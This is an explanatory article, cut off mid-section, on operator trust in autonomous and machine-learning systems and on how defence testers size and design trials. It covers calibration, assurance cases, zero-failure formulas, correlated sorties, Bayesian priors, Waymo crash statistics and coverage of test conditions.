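# Operator trust in autonomous systems and the testing behind it

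## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean in testing

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks such as driving, flying or identifying targets without a person directing each step. Many now use machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The people who operate or supervise these systems must still decide when to leave a task to the machine and when to check its work or take over. Test and evaluation gathers evidence about what a system does and under which conditions. Operator trust matters to testers because a system that does well in trials can still cause harm, or go unused, if its operators expect too much or too little of it.

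Suppose a military vehicle's automated driver has handled long routes in flat country for several weeks without trouble, and the crew has got used to working on maps and radios while it drives. The next route climbs through mountains. The crew must decide whether to let the system drive unsupervised there, although they have not yet seen how it handles hairpin bends or loose rock.

Trust here is the crew's belief that they can depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would matter. Reliance is the crew's act of letting the system drive instead of steering or watching the road themselves. Trustworthiness is how dependably the system does what it should, in stated conditions and with its intended operators. The system may be trustworthy on lowland roads but not on a mountain pass, while the trust the crew formed in the lowlands does not change.

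### How trust can fit or misfit the system

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Much later research builds on their framework, in which experience and information shape a person's beliefs about the automation, those beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude inclines the person towards an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, a crew may trust the automated driver but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but engage it anyway because everyone is busy with something more urgent.

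An early experiment shows the difference between trust and reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. This brought the users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review also finds that researchers still confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. The difference matters to testers because a camera in the cab records whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but not why.

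Official usage has moved towards the same wording. Pomales (2025) reports in the briefing *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* that the US Department of Defense now follows definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and warns that people often confuse or misquote the two terms. The institute's definition places trust in the person's mind and, like the 2004 definition, describes it as an attitude about achieving goals.

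Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual performance across conditions. Overtrust exceeds what that performance warrants, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust matches performance. To illustrate them, suppose the automated driver completes 98 of every 100 lowland routes without help, but only 70 of every 100 mountain routes.

- Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. A crew that expects 95 successes in the mountains is badly calibrated there.
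- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A crew that expects 84 successes everywhere has none. If its routes divide equally between the two terrains, its expectation is exactly right on average, yet it undertrusts the system in the lowlands and overtrusts it in the mountains.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the crew trusts the system to stay in its lane and doubts its judgement of a crumbling road edge. With high temporal specificity, their trust drops when dust covers a sensor and recovers when someone wipes it clean.

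Temporal specificity also covers changes of context, so the move from lowland to mountain tests it. A single trust score averaged over a whole trial can therefore hide the most important error.

Overtrust tends to produce misuse, which is relying on automation that is not up to the task, and undertrust tends to produce disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

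Operators show automation complacency when they check an automated system too little because they assume it is working. They show automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation instead of weighing the other available information. Mehrotra and colleagues note that early writers used both terms for the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it was clearly wrong. But the two require different trials. A tester needs a fault that the system does not announce to detect complacency, and a wrong recommendation with contrary evidence that the operator could see to detect automation bias.

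### A definition that includes the operator

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Engineers ordinarily call a machine trustworthy if it works, but David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, thinks this leaves something out.

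The last condition changes what counts as a failure. Suppose the automated driver performs to specification on every road it was designed for, and the handbook excludes mountain passes. If ordinary crews regularly switch it on in the mountains anyway after a few good weeks, the system fails that condition even though no component has malfunctioned. Tate's own example is a self-driving car that demands sudden, decisive action from a person after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a task in which they have no active part, so improving the driver's intentions will not fix such a design.

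He also cites software that helps physicians read medical images. It improved their detection of cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical use costs rose, detection rates did not improve, and in some cases patients fared worse. Tate reports that this has been explained by the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This is a problem for testers because operators in a test also know they are being watched. If a crew supervises the automated driver carefully during a two-week trial, that is only weak evidence of what it will do in the fourth month of a deployment.

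If correct employment is part of trustworthiness, a test programme must examine how well operators' trust is calibrated, and cannot leave this until the training course. Tate argues that designers build much of the interaction between person and machine into hardware and software, and that later changes to training or the interface generally cannot repair it.

### Naming the claim, or measuring the state of mind

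Tate's larger complaint is that officials and companies use the word "trust" for several different needs and speak of "building in" trust as if it were a component. Under a proposal he cites, for example, testing should build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who hands it a task. The commander needs assurance, which Tate defines as the relevant authorities having enough justified confidence in a system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Justified confidence is the degree of certainty that the collected evidence supports. The operator needs to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on test results but also on the interface, training and time spent with the machine.

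Tate would have a programme write down who needs to be convinced, of what claim, and at what level of confidence, rather than discuss trust in general terms. For the mountain route, one entry might record that the brigade commander wants 90 per cent confidence that, on dry roads below a stated gradient, the vehicle completes at least 95 in 100 routes without leaving the road. A second entry might cover the claim that crews with standard training take back control before the vehicle enters terrain outside its limits. The two claims need different trials. An assurance case is the structured argument that links such claims to their evidence, and the safety and cybersecurity professions already use it routinely. Tate compares the present state of machine learning with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry.

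Yosef Razin, of the same institute, and Kristen Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational test office, argue that trust exists in the operator's mind, however vaguely the public uses the word, and that testers can and should measure it. *Developing AI Trust* (2024) defines trust as a state in which someone gives another party power over some of his goals, believing that he could not have achieved them better alone. Razin and Alexander cite the Patriot missile batteries whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an example of what happens when nobody measures it. They also observe that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, whereas a test organisation should want trust that matches the system.

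The two positions overlap. Razin and Alexander adopt much of Tate's definition of trustworthiness and recommend assurance cases, while Tate accepts that a team's performance depends directly on how far the operator is inclined to rely on the machine. They still disagree about whether a tester who has recorded the crew's behaviour also needs to ask about their state of mind. A crew that keeps its hands on the wheel may distrust the system or may have nothing else to do that day, and a distrustful crew will behave differently from an idle one once the radio traffic picks up. The trial shows only how the crew behaves under its own conditions, and knowing what they believe helps a tester predict how they will behave in others.

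Tate's suspicion of the word "trust" still has some merit, though. Razin and Alexander themselves count more than 60 proposed questionnaires for trust in machines, of widely varying quality. A trust score is most useful when it supports a specific claim, such as the one about crews taking back control. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, takes a middle position. Its committee found that people tend to treat trust as yes-or-no and preferred to ask how users gain justified confidence over time, but it still wanted user trust assessed throughout testing and after fielding.

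### Who tests what

Defence organisations run different kinds of tests. Developmental testing compares a system with its technical specifications, usually while engineers can still change the design. For the automated driver, it might measure how far away the sensors can detect a boulder of a given size. In operational testing, typical users operate the system on realistic missions. For instance, an ordinary crew might have to deliver supplies at night and on schedule. Human-systems integration (HSI) testing examines how well people and the system work together, including trust, workload, usability and training. It would show whether the crew notices the takeover alarm, understands it and has time to respond.

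Human-systems integration (HSI) testing is defined more by what it examines than by when it happens, and it belongs in both developmental and operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists HSI and calibrated trust among the subjects developmental testers should take up early, to avoid costly rework. Operational testers have to address HSI because, as Razin and Alexander put it, nobody can test a system operationally without its operators. Methods have lagged behind these intentions. In 2023, the National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for devising and assessing HSI measures.

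The sequence worked fairly well for older aircraft. Developmental, operational and follow-on tests, together with long use, taught crews how the hardware and software could fail, what each failure looked like in the cockpit and what to do about it. The committee credits this process with much of aircrews' trust in their aircraft. The process depended on a design that engineers could analyse and that changed slowly, and machine learning makes designs harder to analyse and quicker to change.

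The first difficulty in testing machine-learning components is that nobody wrote their behaviour down as rules. For software built on explicit rules, the Department of Defense considers standard methods sufficient, and testers can apply findings about a component to the whole system. A machine-learning model for computer vision may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and most have no plain meaning in terms of the task. An engineer therefore has to test the model on some hairpin bends because there is no rule for them to look up. Since small changes in the input can alter the output, success on one bend is uncertain evidence about the next. The department concludes that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many such components.

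It is also hard to find the limits of a system's operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it has demonstrated acceptable performance. An engine's limits follow largely from physics, but those of a learned vision system depend on what its training data happened to include. The National Academies committee warns that even identifying the gaps in those data can be very difficult. The automated driver might handle steep roads well but fail on wet shale in low sun, a combination that no one thought to list. Razin and Alexander caution that some of these failures may appear only in end-to-end operational testing, and perhaps not even then. A developmental team therefore cannot always tell the operational team reliably where to look for failures, or tell the crew when to stop trusting the machine.

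When conditions in the field differ from the training data, developers commonly retrain the model on new examples, and testers must evaluate the system again. The crew's good weeks in the lowlands were with the old version. An update that improves mountain driving may also change lowland driving, but the vehicle looks the same from the driver's seat either way. Operators and testers then have to check whether the trust they built up earlier is still warranted.

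For these reasons, Tate argues that in all but the simplest cases, a fixed sequence of design, developmental testing, operational testing and field testing cannot assure that people and such systems will work well together. The Department of Defense has responded by describing testing as a continuum, in which testers take part from the start of development and keep evaluating the system once it is in use. Under this approach, an operational crew may use the automated driver while engineers are still changing it, and the crew's misunderstandings can influence the design. Each trial then has to record which version the crew used, so that evidence about their trust in that version is not mistaken for evidence about a later one.

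## How much confidence a number of tests supports

The brigade commander in the mountain example wants 90 per cent confidence that the automated driver completes at least 95 in 100 routes on dry roads below a stated gradient. A test of 45 routes supports that claim if the vehicle completes them all and the test team keeps to one version of the software. That figure depends on assumptions that testers can break without noticing.

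### From a run of successes to a claim

The team wants to show that the vehicle's success rate is at least R. If the true rate is exactly R and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance of two successes in a row is R × R and the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A vehicle with a lower rate would have a smaller chance. Once Rⁿ is small enough, an unbroken run of n successes is hard to explain unless the true rate is at least R.

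The confidence level, C, settles how small is small enough. At 95 per cent confidence, a vehicle that only just falls short may have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test. The team therefore sets Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and takes logarithms to solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a success rate of 0.99, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. The table gives the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence.

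| Success rate the team wants to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The rule works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for a success rate R near 1, ln(R) is close to minus the failure rate. Sixty routes without a failure therefore support a failure rate of at most about 5 per cent, and 300 support 1 per cent. Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many failure-free trials.

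The last column shows how many trials the team needs if one trial fails. The team must add the chance of exactly one failure, n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and the sum must still be 5 per cent or less. For a success rate of 0.99, that takes 473 trials instead of 299.

A plan that allows one failure can still be the better choice. A vehicle that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, with a tenth of the failure rate the requirement allows, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, but a 92 per cent chance of completing 473 with no more than one. A team that can run the longer test is much less likely to reject a good system, but it has to choose its plan before the first trial.

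*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence, in the classical sense used here, means that if the failure rate were above the stated bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. A commander may well misread it as a 95 per cent chance that this vehicle meets the requirement. Nobody can state that chance without some view, formed before testing, of how good the vehicle was likely to be.

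### Why 300 trials can be worth 77

If the vehicle handles all 30 obstacles it encounters on each of ten sorties, or separate outings, that makes 300 successful trials, and the formula appears to support a success rate of 99 per cent. But the encounters on one sortie share the same weather, light and dust on the lens, and perhaps the same fault at start-up, so a problem that affects one encounter probably affects others.

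The intra-sortie correlation measures how similar the results of trials on the same sortie tend to be. It is 0 when the trials are independent and 1 when they always have the same result. If a vehicle fails in 1 per cent of encounters overall, even a correlation of 0.1 means that after one failure, the chance of failure in any other encounter on that sortie is about 11 per cent.

To correct for this, the tester divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per sortie and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 300 successful trials carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. Seventy-seven trials without a failure support a success rate of about 96 per cent rather than 99, so the failure rate that the results allow is almost four times as high.

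Driving further on each sortie would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, ten sorties can never be worth more than 100 independent trials, however many obstacles the vehicle meets on each. Spreading the 300 encounters over 100 sorties of three would make them worth 250 independent trials. The divisor is an approximation, and the team can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because such a test doesn't show whether failures cluster. The team has to take a value from earlier trials of similar equipment or show the result for several plausible values.

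The rule for when to stop testing also affects how much confidence the result supports. Suppose a team plans to run 299 trials with no failures, but extends the test to 473 trials if there is one failure and to 628 if there are two. Each of these tests, if chosen in advance, would give a vehicle with a true success rate just below 99 per cent no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. Using them in sequence raises that chance to about 9 per cent, and every further extension raises it more. A team that restarts its count after each failure and stops at the first run of 299 successes will eventually pass almost any vehicle. One with a true success rate of 99 per cent would need about 1,900 trials on average to pass this way. Teams can check results during testing only if their plan sets the stopping rule in advance and accounts for the repeated checks.

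Repairs cause a similar problem. Suppose the vehicle fails on trial 150, engineers correct the fault, and the next 149 trials succeed. Those 149 trials support a success rate of 98 per cent on their own. Correcting the fault does not justify dropping the failure and reporting 298 successes, because the first 149 came from software that the army will not use, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Counting the earlier successes requires an argument that the repair did not change the rest of the system's behaviour.

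### Where testing runs out

For systems whose failure could kill many people, reliability requirements are so strict that even perfect test results cannot confirm them. Aviation and similar fields have traditionally required a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over missions of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for the stricter figure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met that figure would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and those testing 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. A single failure would also be far too little data for a precise estimate.

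Butler and Finelli then considered whether repairing bugs as they were found could shorten the testing time. Reliability growth models use the record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair. In one experiment they used, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Rarer faults take longer to find, so the method is slowest when the required reliability is highest.

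Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They pointed out that someone who starts with no other knowledge and sees a system run for t hours without failure can give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours. They thought that combining tests with other kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not strong enough for requirements of this order.

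These results do not cover all critical software. Butler and Finelli's figures show that if a system handles only one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing time falls to about 16 months. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it cannot be tested faster this way. Ashmore, of the British defence ministry's laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case and that engineers who do not attempt it may miss chances to reduce risk. He also thought it unlikely to be practical in every case, so he and NASA's Butler and Finelli disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

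Road vehicles have to meet a less extreme standard, but deaths are still rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars for RAND, an American research organisation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

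Showing that the cars are better than people takes far more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three outcomes, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
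| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is based on an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. If the team accepts a 50 per cent chance, the figure for deaths falls to 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving to demonstrate safety in terms of deaths before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

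### What driverless mileage now supports

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost reached the first of those totals, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The timing fits a finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) found that much of what people learn about a system's performance comes after formal testing has ended.

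Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is roughly 180 crashes where the human rate would predict about 1,020, a reduction of 82 per cent. With 180 crashes, chance could shift Waymo's rate by some 15 per cent either way, far too little to account for the reduction. Crashes with serious injury or death are rarer, about 3 where the human rate predicts 58, but that difference is also too large to be due to chance.

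Peer-reviewed work on smaller mileages also found reductions in crashes. A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 56.7 million Waymo miles and separated crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's latest figures, injury crashes at intersections are down by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48 per cent.

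Waymo produced much of this research, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, is a useful check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compares only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and finds that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that the study covered 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, against 222 billion miles of human driving. With only 64 crashes, Waymo's rate is uncertain by about 25 per cent, but even at the top of that range it would be some 60 per cent below the human rate. The institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. However, the 50 million miles are part of Waymo's total, so the study reanalyses some of the same driving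 and cannot confirm the results for the rest.

Results for single cities are much less certain. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the institute's figures ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two Austin figures do not contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash over different periods, but the earlier one alone would have given a city official little basis for judging Waymo's safety.

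With so many miles, the human benchmark is the larger source of doubt. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56) are similar, but it reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix because its benchmark for human drivers is over three times higher in San Francisco. The benchmark also includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. That is still a large reduction, but the difference is probably bigger than any change another 50 million miles would produce.

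Another possible objection is that Waymo's new cars are being compared with older ones. Research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles addressed this by adding a benchmark of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims in that research were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for the newer cars. Philip Koopman, who writes on automated vehicle safety, nevertheless lists paid insurance claims among the unfair baselines in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He adds that vehicles can have a low net failure rate and still drive negligently or shift risk from one group to another.

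Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, and the French technology site Clubic notes, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, that the company does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5 per cent chance of recording none over that distance. If a fleet recorded one death, it would need 435 million miles to support the same confidence that it is safer than human drivers. If driverless cars really cut deaths by 80 per cent, a fleet would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that they are any safer than human drivers.

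Even that comparison would be rough. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures leave motorways out. Quartz (2026) also reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The Czech site Auto.cz adds, in *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, that snow is rare in these cities and that the total goes back to 2019, so it covers several generations of software. Nobody sat at the wheel, so these miles provide no evidence about whether a crew supervising an automated driver would notice in time that it was failing.

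### Adding what testers already know

A military programme may have a few hundred trials rather than millions of miles, so it has good reason to use existing knowledge of the system as well, which Bayesian methods allow. The tester starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the system's possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. From the posterior, the tester can give the commander the kind of statement he wanted, such as a 95 per cent probability that the success rate is at least 99 per cent.

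With a prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the tester needs 298 clean trials for this statement, one fewer than under the classical formula. If the vehicle has already completed 200 simulated routes without a failure, and he counts each as equal to a real one, he needs 98 real trials. If he counts each as half a real route, he needs 198.

The objection is that the prior can largely determine the result. With full credit for the simulated routes, the tester would report 87 per cent confidence before the vehicle had driven a real route. If the simulator renders wet rock badly, that figure reflects the simulator's faults as much as the vehicle's merits, and the 98 real routes may be too few to correct it. But if the team refused all earlier evidence, it would have to repeat work that may have been sound. The flat prior is not neutral either, because it gives even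 odds that the vehicle fails more than half its routes, which hardly any engineer would believe of a system that had reached a formal trial.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit what the tester has to assume. Few people can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, but an engineer might say he is 80 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes how the tester then uses whichever prior consistent with this partial belief gives the least confidence in the final claim.

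For the claim that the vehicle fails at most once in 100 routes, the worst prior puts the engineer's 80 per cent at exactly one failure in 1,000 and the other 20 per cent just above one in 100. The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at 4 to 1. Each clean trial multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, because a clean trial is slightly more likely if the vehicle has the lower failure rate. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes 173 clean trials.

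The method was first developed for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where any failure is serious and no failures occur in testing. The 2019 and 2020 papers extended it to road testing, where some failures will occur. The references in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) include work by some of the same researchers that applies conservative methods to tests that may be correlated and to vehicles that developers have improved since testing them.

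Conservative inference protects against invented detail in the prior, but the result still depends on the engineer's starting belief. If he were 90 per cent confident instead of 80, the vehicle would need only 83 clean trials. At 50 per cent it would need 326, more than under the classical rule, and at 95 per cent it would need none. The 80 per cent figure therefore needs its own evidence, such as a record of how often earlier systems from the same process met a similar standard. If testers report the result both with and without the earlier evidence, the commander can see how much of the claim depends on what they believed beforehand.

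## How the variety of test conditions limits what can be claimed

The formulas for trial counts assume that every trial is a sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. A team that runs 299 trials without a failure on dry lowland roads has good evidence about those roads, but 3,000 more such trials would add almost no evidence about mountain passes. How much the team can claim about other conditions depends on test variety, which is the range of conditions and combinations of conditions that its trials covered.

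### When an average hides a failure

A hypothetical threat-recognition software aid searches a drone's video for military vehicles and marks them for the operator. Testers run 300 trials with one vehicle in each and count a failure when the aid misses it. They fly most of the trials over open ground near their base.

| Terrain | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
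| Open ground | 270 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 1.4% |
| Forest | 30 | 3 | 10% | 2 to 27% |
| Both together | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2 to 2.9% |

The pooled success rate is 99 per cent, but the aid misses one vehicle in ten over forest. If terrain made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of all three failures falling among the 30 forest trials.

The pooled rate holds only for a unit that flies a tenth of its missions over forest, as the testers did. For a unit that flies 60 per cent of its missions over forest, the expected failure rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0%, or 6 per cent. With so few forest trials, the true figure could plausibly be from just over 1 per cent to 16 per cent. The pooled interval stops at 2.9 per cent, well below the expected 6 per cent. An operator in that unit who has heard "99 per cent" will expect one missed vehicle in 100 rather than about six.

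Another 700 trials over open ground without a failure would raise the pooled success rate to 99.7 per cent, but the aid would be just as poor over forest. If the testers had divided their 300 trials in the same proportions as the unit's missions, they would have flown 180 over forest. At the same failure rate, they would have seen about 18 failures there, which would have narrowed the interval for the failure rate over forest to between 6 and 15 per cent.

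Separating the results by terrain works here because terrain happens to be the condition that matters. Perhaps all three failures involved wet conifers at dusk, but dividing 30 trials by tree type, moisture and light leaves too few in each group to tell whether that combination mattered. If the testers split the results in enough ways afterwards, some group will look bad by chance, so they have to decide before the flights which conditions to compare.

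### Why success carries over less well for machines

A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour and pass them to drive on roads neither has seen, because examiners already know a great deal about people. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) give the example of walking in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*. Testers can expect any 18-year-old to walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because people have a general method of walking. They cannot assume that a machine has one, so they need evidence for each surface. This argument rests on common experience rather than an experiment, and people do fall on ice. But testers know roughly which surfaces will trouble a person, and they don't know this about a new machine.

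Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) use an image classifier to illustrate how training data limit a learned system in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. If the classifier's training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers, it will probably do badly on cougars, even though its code and design contain no errors. The threat-recognition aid may similarly have learned to look for a vehicle's complete outline, which works on grass but not under branches. Software that had learned to recognise wheels, tracks and turrets separately might do equally well on grass, so testers cannot distinguish the two by running trials over open ground, however many they run.

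Physics explains why a Doppler radar, which detects motion, easily picks out a fast vehicle but may be unable to tell a parked one from its background. Sparrow and colleagues point out that no comparable theory predicts which problems will be hard for an autonomous system.

They also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If two sentries each miss 10 per cent of vehicles in a forest, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only 1 per cent of the time. Two copies of the aid watching the same trees could both miss a vehicle nearly 10 per cent of the time.

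Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, report that a model trained to recognise aircraft in satellite-style images of Southern California performed worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images showed no drop on the southern ones. The northern images covered more of the south's combinations of conditions than the southern images covered of the north's. One pair of regions is not enough to prove that the missing combinations caused the drop, but a second experiment gives more direct evidence. When researchers retrained a model with a few images added from the new region, images chosen to supply the missing combinations improved accuracy more than the same number chosen at random.

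### Choosing the conditions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to define the range of conditions in which people will use a system, and to justify their conclusions about its performance across that whole range. They start by listing factors, the features of a mission that might affect the result. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) groups these under weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces. For the aid, the list might include vegetation, light, season, the drone's height, the camera angle, the type of vehicle and how its crew has hidden it. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations.

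Testers need help from people who know different things about the system. An operator may know that crews like to park along the shaded edge of a wood, and a developer may know that all the training images date from summer. A team that can retrain the model can also check whether a factor matters. Lanus and Freeman describe a method in which researchers leave one combination of conditions out of the training data, train a new model and compare its results on images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both how many of the model's detections were correct and how many aircraft it found. Season affected only how many it found. The maximum camera angle affected neither, though a tester might have expected it to.

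Testers then choose the levels, or values, for each factor, such as day, dusk and night for light. Levels that are too broad, like "forest" for both bare birches and dense spruce, hide failures as pooling does. Narrower levels quickly add to the work, because ten factors have 59,049 combinations with three levels each and more than a million with four.

Next, the testers weight the conditions by expected use, which they can estimate from mission plans and records. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that statistical sampling can work for autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know how often each condition will occur. That is a good reason to distrust a single overall failure rate. The problem matters less if testers report a separate rate for each condition, because a commander can then apply the weights for his own mission. If he expects to fly 20 per cent of the mission over forest, the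 aid's estimated failure rate is 2 per cent. If he expects to fly 90 per cent of it over forest, the estimate rises to 9 per cent.

Weighting leaves rare conditions with too few trials. If the unit expects snow on 2 per cent of its missions, a proportional plan would include only six snow trials out of 300. Even if all six succeeded, the failure rate in snow could still be as high as 39 per cent. Testers therefore run extra trials in rare but important conditions, then weight the results by each condition's expected share of missions when they calculate the average.

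Hostile conditions differ because an enemy can choose them. Once the enemy learns that the aid often misses vehicles under trees, he will park all his vehicles there, and the failure rate will rise from 6 to 10 per cent with no change to the software. The aid's worst result under conditions the enemy can create then matters more than its average result. War can also change conditions in ways nobody chose. In 2003, Patriot batteries faced air traffic that their tests had not matched.

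The last step is to search for the boundary of the operating envelope. The department recommends starting with large batches of cheap trials to find the rough limits, then concentrating the expensive ones where testers will learn most, since a trial the system is sure to pass or fail adds little information.

Suppose the aid works well with no tree cover and fails often when the canopy is closed. Testers could run a batch of trials at 50 per cent cover, then at 75 if the aid does well or 25 if it does badly, and keep halving the gap. Four batches would locate the limit to within about 6 percentage points. Each batch needs enough trials to distinguish good performance from luck. The method also assumes that performance falls steadily as the canopy thickens. A learned system may fail at 40 per cent cover and recover at 70 if its training images included dense plantations but few half-open woods.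 Testers should therefore also run some trials throughout the range of cover they believe to be safe.

Trials near the boundary of the operating envelope are difficult by design, so their failure rate does not estimate the failure rate on missions. They can be used to map where the aid has worked acceptably, where it has failed and where nobody has tested it. The untested conditions need their own label, because readers can easily mistake an absence of reported failures for a good result.

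### Covering combinations of conditions

If the testers fly only over open ground at noon and over forest at dusk, they cannot tell whether trees or poor light caused the failures. In a designed experiment, they vary several factors in a planned pattern to separate the effects. The simplest plan here is to run equal numbers of trials in all four combinations of terrain and time of day.

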